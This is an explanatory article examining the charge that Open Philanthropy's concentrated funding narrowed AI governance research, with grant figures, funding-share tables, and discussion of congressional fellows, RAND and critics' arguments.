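# The charge that concentrated philanthropic funding narrowed AI governance research

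## Open Philanthropy, AI governance research and what the funder is accused of

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In AI governance research, lawyers, political scientists, economists and computer scientists at universities, think tanks and small nonprofits study these and propose changes. For most of the field's first decade, much of the research relied on funding from one American grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics say this concentration of money narrowed the field, while defenders say Open Philanthropy built a field nobody else would pay for.

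AI governance research covers questions that seem to have little in common. One is whether software that ranks job applicants favours some groups over others, and how an outsider could tell. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of such tools. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the usual measures, which compare selection rates across groups. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men to an interview and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. Under the federal four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Calculating the ratio is easier than dealing with the problems that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, which analysed audits that employers had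 commissioned under the law. Both researchers work for an auditing firm and so have a stake in the business, but any auditor would have to deal with the difficulties they list, which concern what data an audit needs, which demographic groups it covers and how reliable the records are.

If several governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, each suspecting the others of cheating, they would need a way to check compliance. Most proposals rely on controlling specialised chips, because training such systems takes very large numbers of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and work out what inspectors would have to do. Inspectors would have to stop the operators of declared sites from running banned work, track every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and find undeclared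 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are feasible, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but the computing power needed for a dangerous system may fall over time, and then much smaller buildings would matter. Nuclear inspections are only a partial guide, because border guards can detect radioactive material and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, chips are not radioactive.

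An auditor of hiring systems has a statute and a file of past decisions to work from, while a treaty researcher has neither and is trying to prevent something that has not happened. Both jobs centre on checking an owner's claims about a machine when the owner would rather not be checked. A capable young researcher could plausibly go into either, so it matters who is offering the salaries.

### Where the funder came from

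Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and wanted advice on what to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, their meeting with GiveWell led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which could look into any cause anywhere and was not limited to charities with a proven record. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, began working on AI in 2015, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and dropped the word "Project" in late 2019. The two organizations separated legally and financially but kept personal ties. GiveWell (2017), on a page it has since updated, notes that Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and that GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on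 Coefficient Giving's.

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and others paid for them. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on others to review proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes how staff investigate an opportunity and recommend a grant, which a separate legal entity then awards. That entity may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor directs gifts) or an affiliate that can do more political work. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz is also a member. The adviser and the main donor are therefore formally separate but closely connected, and a critic who treats them as one is making only a small mistake.

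The distinction between staff and donors matters because a proposal needed both the staff's approval and the donors' willingness to fund it, and the two groups could disagree. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a few weeks before the renaming, staff wrote that they sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, citing some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

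Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving partly to reflect a change in whose money it handles. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of the organisation's history its staff had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", that outsiders took the two for the same thing, and that this was no longer quite right. Money from other donors passed $100 million in 2024 and $200 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is still only about a fifth of the $1 billion or more that the organisation directed that year, and it covers every cause from lead poisoning to housing, so it is little guide to AI governance funding in particular. The post also gives a less flattering reason for dropping the word "Open". In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. This leaves less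 public evidence of why a given project did or did not get money than the old name suggests.

### What the funder was looking for

Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer in charge of this area, set out Open Philanthropy's aims in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, published in December 2020. He defines AI governance broadly, to include both research and what he calls practice and influence, meaning work to get good ideas adopted. Within that field, Open Philanthropy had a much narrower focus, which was to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI". He defines this as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had.

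The definition depends on the size of the effect, so it does not require a machine that thinks like a person. Muehlhauser's example is a handful of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and, in the worst case, cause a large war. That would be a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a global scale. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

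This choice of focus draws on effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Open Philanthropy's founders and early staff were sympathetic to the movement (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If very many people may live after us, then even a small cut in the chance of losing the whole future seems very valuable. Muehlhauser places the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated portfolio".

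Effective altruism has since become a term of abuse in Washington. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Trump officials attacked the movement while arguing against AI regulation. The complaint about research funding is separate and older, and it comes largely from academics who want more regulation of AI and from people in or near the movement.

Many of those academics care most about near-term harms, the harms from systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave a typical list to Politico's Brendan Bordelon for his October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*: bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and the loss of privacy. People throughout the dispute contrast these harms with catastrophic risk, but the distinction is crude. Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020)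 shows that writers who use the labels mix up several different things: when a problem arises, what technology it involves, how speculative it is, how much is at stake and how long the consequences last. An AI-assisted attack on a country's hospitals, for example, would use existing technology and could do enormous damage, so it fits neither category well. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the two-way split has led researchers to neglect whatever falls in between. If so, some of the narrowing came from habits of thought that didn't depend on funding.

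Muehlhauser acknowledged that "relatively few people who work on AI governance share our focus". He found this understandable, since the issues are speculative and may be impossible to act on until later. He also said that much of the work Open Philanthropy funded would concern immediate problems, and that grantees need not care about transformative AI as long as their work had a decent chance of improving how it turned out. No one disputes that the funder had a preference, but people disagree about how it affected everyone else's work.

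### Four versions of the charge

People who say that the money did harm are often making quite different complaints.

- Open Philanthropy steered the field toward catastrophic risk from future systems and away from the harms that existing systems already do.
- Researchers who have its grants, or hope for them, censor their own criticism for fear of losing the money, a chilling effect that can operate whether or not the funder would ever punish anyone.
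- Financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, tilted the research that Open Philanthropy paid for toward conclusions that suit those companies.
- Open Philanthropy paid for papers and neglected advocacy, the work of persuading lawmakers and the public to act on them.

No single reform would satisfy both the first and the last of these complaints. Suppose the funder moves $10 million from a think tank that studies treaty verification to campaigners who lobby Congress for the treaty. The advocacy critic would be delighted, but the steering critic would think things had got worse, because the funder would be promoting the same preoccupation more loudly. If the $10 million went to audits of hiring software instead, the steering critic would be pleased, and the advocacy critic would see money leave the problem they consider most important. Both could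 be right about the facts, since a funder can put too much weight on catastrophic risk and, within that, too much on papers.

They also give opposite impressions of Washington. Bordelon described a network of fellows and think-tank experts, funded by Open Philanthropy, that had spread through congressional offices and federal agencies. The advocacy critics see hardly anyone there pressing for a law. Part of the difference is that a fellow on a senator's staff is not a campaigner. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that places the fellows, told Bordelon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Steering critics doubt that this settles much, because a staff member can shape what a senator worries about without lobbying.

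The complaints about fear and company ties are different because they concern what researchers are willing to conclude. A field could cover many topics and still be timid about a few important ones, such as whether the leading companies should be building these systems at all.

### What "narrowed" has to mean

The charge that funding narrowed the field depends on what researchers would have studied if the funding had been different. Comparing the field in 2015 with the field in 2023 can't settle this, because the field grew a great deal in those years and could still have ended up narrower than it would otherwise have been, even though on almost any count researchers were studying more questions by 2023. The two natural counterfactuals are that Open Philanthropy never took up AI, or that the same amount of money came from many donors with different views.

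An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 80 working on near-term harms and 20 on catastrophic risk. If a large funder pays for 50 new posts on catastrophic risk and fills them from outside the field, the share working on catastrophic risk rises from 20 percent to 47 percent, and nobody has left near-term harms. This is addition. If the funder instead creates no new posts and persuades 27 of the original 80 to change subject, the share also rises to 47 percent, but near-term harms has lost a third of its researchers. This is displacement, and the shares alone cannot distinguish it from addition.

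Compared with a world without the funder, only displacement narrows the field, but addition can also narrow it compared with a world of many donors. If ten foundations had paid for those 50 posts, perhaps 20 would have gone to catastrophic risk and the rest to surveillance, labour markets and problems that no single foundation would have thought of. Nobody lost a job in the addition case, but some questions still went unasked.

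According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress when its grants began. If that is right, the first comparison, with a field without Open Philanthropy, would show far less research on catastrophic risk but not necessarily more on anything else. The second comparison is with a field that had more donors, and the staff's October 2025 appeal for more funders is relevant to it. In the appeal they called themselves and Good Ventures "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", said that others could correct their blind spots, and admitted that they had been slow to see how much technical safety work had become worth funding. They were trying to attract rich donors, so they had strong reason to emphasize the gaps, and the appeal covers AI safety as a whole, not just governance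 research. Even so, they were saying that a field with more donors would find things they had missed, which is most of what the second comparison requires.

A count of papers or policy ideas could make a literature look broad when most of it repeats itself. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred separate measures. They found that most of the measures were slight variants of the same few approaches, and that the proposals gave much more attention to policing declared sites than to finding hidden ones. They did not look at who had paid for the proposals, so their result is not evidence against any funder.

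## Who paid for AI governance research before 2023

In August 2015, AI governance had one large donor. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists the others that Open Philanthropy's staff, who still worked inside GiveWell, had found working on risks from advanced AI. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, to pass on to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) each had a budget of about $1 million a year. MIRI worked on the technical problem of keeping a very capable AI system's goals in line with human ones. FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, worked mainly on broad questions of strategy, the closest thing at the time to what people now call AI governance research.

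Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's grant round, about 11 percent of the combined sum, so that the Future of Life Institute could accept more proposals. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the winning projects covered AI's economic effects, autonomous weapons, and ways to align future systems with human values.

Musk then turned to OpenAI, a nonprofit at the time. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Musk was putting his time and significant funding into it. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size that focused on risks from advanced AI. He thought government funders were interested but heavily constrained, and that individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem. The investor Peter Thiel, once MIRI's lead donor, seems to have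 stopped giving in this area around 2015, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*.

Karnofsky was arguing that Open Philanthropy should make AI a priority, so he had a reason to stress how little others were doing. He did not say that nobody funded research on AI and society in general. He expected to give less attention to job losses and inequality from automation, partly because he thought others neglected them somewhat less.

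### How much there was to spend

The best contemporary estimate of yearly spending comes from a table published in February 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. The table covers spending by people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. Spending on "AI strategy", which includes long-term policy and governance questions, was $0.80 million in 2014, $0.93 million in 2015 and $1.50 million in 2016, with $2.14 million forecast for 2017. Technical research grew much faster, and strategy's share of all spending fell from 46 percent in 2014 to 23 percent in 2016.

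CEA suspected that strategy lagged because nobody had worked out how to train people for it, and suggested setting up a PhD or master's course. If so, the field was short of training as well as money. There was also little to join outside Oxford. CEA mentions a small team at Yale working on the global politics of AI, but most of its members worked for little or no pay.

These figures are rough, as CEA warned. Its table implies that strategy spending rose 61 percent in 2016, but its text gives the growth as about 20 percent. More importantly, CEA deliberately left out people working on near-term AI policy, so the figures don't show the size of the whole field.

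### Open Philanthropy's grants

In his December 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed the 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He guessed that more than 90 percent of the money went to governance work in 22 of the grants, and less than 35 percent in 11. Open Philanthropy made one of the grants in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. Muehlhauser explained that annual spending depended on staff time and the opportunities available. The recipients include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the World Economic Forum, neither of which is an effective altruist organisation.

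The number of grants is a poor guide to the money, because one of the two grants in 2019 was far larger than all the other governance grants up to that point. The main ones before 2023 were:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Allan Dafoe | $429,770 | Research on the global politics of AI |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity and broad strategy |
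| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support |
| 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 | Research and training, over two years |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $4,816,710 | AI policy and governance, over three years |

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began as a programme inside FHI and grew out of the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy had first supported Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and then, as Good Ventures records, at Oxford. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank on defence policy.

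CSET received by far the most money. Its launch grant averaged $11 million a year, about five times what CEA had expected everyone to spend on AI strategy in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder's staff thought that American national security officials cared too much about staying technologically ahead and too little about accidents and arms races, and that good advice might correct this. They also trusted the founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, and wrote that they would reconsider their support if he left. They listed as one risk of the grant that CSET would draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early.

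News reports usually give CSET's 2021 money as $42 million. That figure appears to combine two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, $38.92 million for general support and $3.33 million for a study of risky biological research. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants bring its total to about $105 million. *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self fund through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, names only two other outside contributors, the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities. Hewlett gave $2 million in 2019 and, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*, $3 million more in March 2022, both for work on AI and cybersecurity. Leaving aside whatever the network gave, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 percent of the outside money.

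FHI is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy lists about $20.4 million in grants to it, but only the $2 million of general support in 2017 is listed under AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the large 2018 award also paid for biosecurity researchers and a training programme for young scholars. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35 percent of both grants went to governance, which would put governance funding below about $5 million.

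CNAS received small grants before its multi-year grant in 2022, which is larger than the table shows. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a typical small award of $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to prevent miscalculation between states with military AI. The 2022 grant rose to $5,149,398 after an update in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Totals of Open Philanthropy's grants therefore differ slightly depending on when they were calculated.

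Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, added up Open Philanthropy's grants for potential risks from AI on 1 December 2021 and got $196 million. The figure appears in a footnote to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), their critique of existential risk research. They cautioned that not all of the money was for work on existential risk. Not all of it was for governance either, because the category also includes technical research.

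Two recipients also account for most of the $196 million total. CSET's three AI grants make up $102 million, or 52 percent, assuming that the August 2021 grant was in the database by then. Another $30 million went to OpenAI in 2017, as Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. That leaves about $64 million for everyone else, spread over more than six years. A critic who cites $196 million as the budget for existential risk research is therefore counting mostly grants to a national security think tank and an AI company.

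### The other donors

Three other funds and one institute could have given AI governance researchers an alternative before 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, began making grants in 2019. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the fund's spending on AI safety at about $7 million in 2022. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from Tallinn's fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

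The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, often to individuals who wanted to retrain or work independently. The same overview of AI safety funding reports that about 40 percent of the fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* recounts that an Open Philanthropy employee, Asya Bergal, also chaired the fund until the two organisations decided to become more independent. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could still apply to the fund, but it was not a fully separate source of money.

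The FTX Future Fund came closest to making this funding less concentrated. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022. By August it had promised about $32 million to AI safety projects, by the overview's estimate, nearly five times what Tallinn's fund spent on them that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. The overview leaves out grants promised after August because many of those recipients had to return the money, and its estimate may also include earlier promises that went unpaid. *Observations on the funding landscape* puts the loss of expected future funding much higher than these grants, at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year for longtermist causes of all kinds. For about nine months the field had a second very large donor, but it came from the same movement and had much the same priorities.

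In 2021 FLI started a $25 million AI safety programme with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the same year it received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, according to the overview, more than three times Cremer and Kemp's tally for Open Philanthropy. The overview's chart of grants rightly excludes this sum, since a gift to a grantmaker pays for no research until the grantmaker spends it. But by the end of 2022 the donation had given a second organisation the means to fund the field on Open Philanthropy's scale.

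### Money for AI ethics

All of these donors were interested in catastrophic risk. Other foundations were early funders of research on bias, accountability and the power of technology companies. By 2017 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had raised $26 million, about twelve times CEA's forecast for AI strategy that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists its donors as the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. CEA had noticed a new $27 million centre at the Media Lab, almost certainly the same project, but said its plans were unspecified.

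The Ford and MacArthur foundations were also in this group. Both contributed to the $3.7 million that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru used to open the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, a year after her departure from Google.

Governments spent more than any of these foundations, but it is hard to say how much of the money went to governance. According to the overview, Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million (about $150 million) in 2022 for doctoral training centres in AI. The priority areas included agriculture, defence, health and "responsible and trustworthy AI".

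### What counts as the field

Open Philanthropy's share of the field's funding depends on which work counts as part of the field, and scholars disagree about that. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics and work on extreme risk as two communities, but say they share many concerns, including independent auditing.

We can calculate the effect from the sums above. Open Philanthropy's grants mainly for AI governance totaled about $110.4 million before 2023: $101.9 million for CSET, $5.1 million for CNAS, $3.0 million for GovAI and $0.4 million for Dafoe's work at Oxford. Among other funders, Tallinn's fund gave GovAI $0.6 million and Hewlett gave CSET $5 million. The table starts with these grants and then includes a wider set.

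| What counts as the field | Open Philanthropy ($ million) | Others ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term governance, without CSET | 8.5 | 0.6 | 93% |
| Long-term governance, with CSET | 110.4 | 5.6 | 95% |
| The above plus the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | 110.4 | 31.6 | 78% |
| The above plus all the British doctoral money | 110.4 | 181.6 | 38% |
| Long-term governance and the Initiative, without CSET | 8.5 | 26.6 | 24% |

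Whether to count CSET as AI governance research affects the funding totals more than almost any other choice. Muehlhauser counted its launch grant as more than 90 percent governance, and Open Philanthropy paid for it out of concern about advanced AI. But the reports The Hoya gives as examples cover military AI, robotics patents and small data, and many of CSET's readers would call it a national security think tank with an interest in technology. With the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative in the total, leaving CSET out cuts Open Philanthropy's share from 78 percent to 24 percent. If CSET's work was mostly about present-day security policy, then Open Philanthropy spent most of its governance money on something other than the long-term risks that critics say crowded out work on present harms.

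The wide shares are too high because the list of other funders is incomplete. It leaves out law professors on university salaries and ethics teams at technology companies, and it includes hardly any government grants. Adding Gebru's institute lowers the 78 percent to 76, and a few dozen more grants of that size would lower it a good deal further. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million in 2018 for a college of computing. Counting that as well would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 17 percent, but the figure would then measure funding for computer science departments more than for governance.

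The narrow shares may also be too high, since they leave out grants from rival funds that nobody has sorted into governance and technical work. But even if every AI safety dollar from Musk's 2015 gift ($10 million), the FTX Future Fund ($32 million), Buterin's programme ($25 million), the Long-Term Future Fund (about $10 million) and Tallinn's fund (about $23 million up to 2022) had gone to governance, along with Hewlett's $5 million, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied 51 percent of the total. This assumption is far too generous to the rivals, because much of their money paid for technical research and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's came from Open Philanthropy. The total also leaves out Open Philanthropy's mixed grants. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35 and 90 percent of the OpenAI grant supported governance work, which would add at least $10 million to Open Philanthropy's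 contribution.

Open Philanthropy's share of long-term governance funding was between half and 95 percent, probably nearer the top, and almost all of it depended on CSET. Without CSET, the same generous test gives Open Philanthropy only 8 percent, because it credits the other funds with $100 million against Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million. That low figure reflects the test's assumptions more than how the field was actually funded. GovAI is the only organisation in this group whose two main funders are both on record, and Open Philanthropy provided about 83 percent of their combined money.

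## The case that the money steered the field toward catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy could change what Washington talked about without paying for most AI research. It only had to pay for enough of the people whom lawmakers turned to when they first took up the subject. Critics who accuse it of steering argue roughly as follows:

1. Open Philanthropy cared more about catastrophic risk than about near-term harms.
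2. Its money placed people in congressional offices and federal agencies, and paid for think tanks that advise them.
3. Lawmakers, officials and researchers have limited attention, so the time they give to one kind of risk comes out of the time they give to another.
4. Near-term harms therefore lost ground.

Muehlhauser said openly in 2020 that Open Philanthropy's focus was transformative AI, and reporters have documented the placements in detail. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the people Open Philanthropy paid for passed on its priorities, which most of the replies deny.

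### The fellows in Congress

Most of what the public knows about the placements comes from Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation of October 2023. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with his inquiry into AI regulation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two of the committees developing AI rules. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970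 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. He told Bordelon that people were pushing long-term risk as the only thing worth caring about, and he asked what evidence supported the claims and how likely they were to come true. He and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who listed near-term harms for Bordelon, both worried about which risks were being emphasized. The investigation provides strong evidence of where the fellows worked but weaker evidence of their influence there.

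The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and noticed that people who understood the technology struggled to get policy jobs because they had never worked in government. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and talk to offices that might host them. If a fellow and an office agree on a placement, Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years, usually at $105,000 a year.

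Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon had run independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, took no policy positions, and let fellows and their hosts choose the work. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. Some of the fellows' work supports this account. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of near-term problem the critics wanted more people to study. One fellow helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests.

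The donor policy addresses only part of the worry. A donor could have no view on any bill and still want more people in Washington who think about advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, the two technologies at the centre of Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risk. A fellowship for civil rights lawyers or labour economists, under the same hands-off rules, would have given the same senators staff with different concerns.

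The influence can also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends giving to Horizon, found that every fellow who had finished the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service. That was an early result from a small group, but it matters to the critics because a funder that pays for a year of someone's time may influence their career for much longer.

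By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article focuses mainly on export controls on advanced chips. One fellow, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had worked in support of the controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

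Even a yes would have been hard to interpret, because effective altruists tend to like export controls for slowing a potentially dangerous race, while defence hawks like them for holding back China's military. A Republican senator from Indiana could easily have wanted the bill without a fellow in the office. Someone close to Horizon also told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

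Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever they personally believe. Horizon's replies about independence and ideological variety don't fully answer this objection, because a conflict of interest exists even if no one acts on it. However, Stretton called the fellows the AI industry's staffers, which treats Open Philanthropy and the AI companies as one. The case about company ties covers how closely they were connected.

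Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the Examiner reports. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon needed a wider range of donors. The largest gifts that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists for 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, and the tax filings name the manager but not the original donor, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Horizon has become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

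Lazzaro's comparison with corporate lobbying makes all this look smaller. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on AI and everything else, and Horizon's first-year budget was about 4 percent of that. But Horizon fellows work on the Senate staffs that lobbyists have to get meetings with.

### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon's investigation also covered Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government, mostly on defence. One gift of $5.5 million came in April. Open Philanthropy left the spending to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Another gift went to biosecurity. Politico put it at $10 million, but Open Philanthropy now lists it as $14 million. A third gift,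 of $10.5 million, came in October, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes it as also being for Matheny to allocate. Using the $14 million figure, the three gifts total $30 million. A smaller gift of $2.5 million followed in May 2025, part of which went to a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

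The best answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy dictated RAND's research is that Matheny decided how to use the money, so Open Philanthropy did not choose the projects. But it did choose to back Matheny. It had funded CSET partly because he was the founding director, and it funded RAND after he moved there. A funder that picks a leader whose judgement it already trusts has less need to pick projects. CSET can defend itself in a similar way by pointing to the range of its publications, although that would not reassure someone who thinks national security crowds out civil rights.

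The best evidence that the money reached the people who set agendas is a remark by Matheny. According to the Examiner, he told RAND staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. On 30 October, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This was roughly what people worried about catastrophic risk had asked for.

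The order also had whole sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. If catastrophic risk had pushed near-term harms off the agenda, the loss should have been easiest to see in this document, yet those harms took up much of it. Congress also addressed some present harms in 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Displacement is still possible, because an order drafted without RAND's advice might have gone further on discrimination. But the critics conclude that near-term harms lost ground, and in the executive order both near-term harms and catastrophic risk gained attention.

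### The AI ethics version

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in a 2022 Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, that effective altruism's rich donors were funding a kind of safety research that helped drive the race to build very powerful general AI. Meanwhile, she argued, people harmed by existing systems got little help. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the ambition to build powerful general AI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They argued for building narrow systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can test whether those work.

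On this view, funding research on catastrophic risk does harm even when it creates new jobs and takes nothing from anyone else, because each new paper on superhuman AI makes the technology look more powerful and more inevitable. That impression benefits the companies building it.

*Nature*'s editors made a milder version of the complaint in 2023, telling readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial. The title refers to its main idea, that people should take a very large possible disaster seriously even if it is quite unlikely. Under this rule, Venkatasubramanian's question about likelihood still needs an answer, but a low probability would no longer be a reason to drop the subject.

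*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, it examines whether the effect happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. One effect critics cite is increased hype and investment. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk attracted some of the money, extra investment could increase attention to present harms, since more people would be using the products. The paper also notes that AI companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

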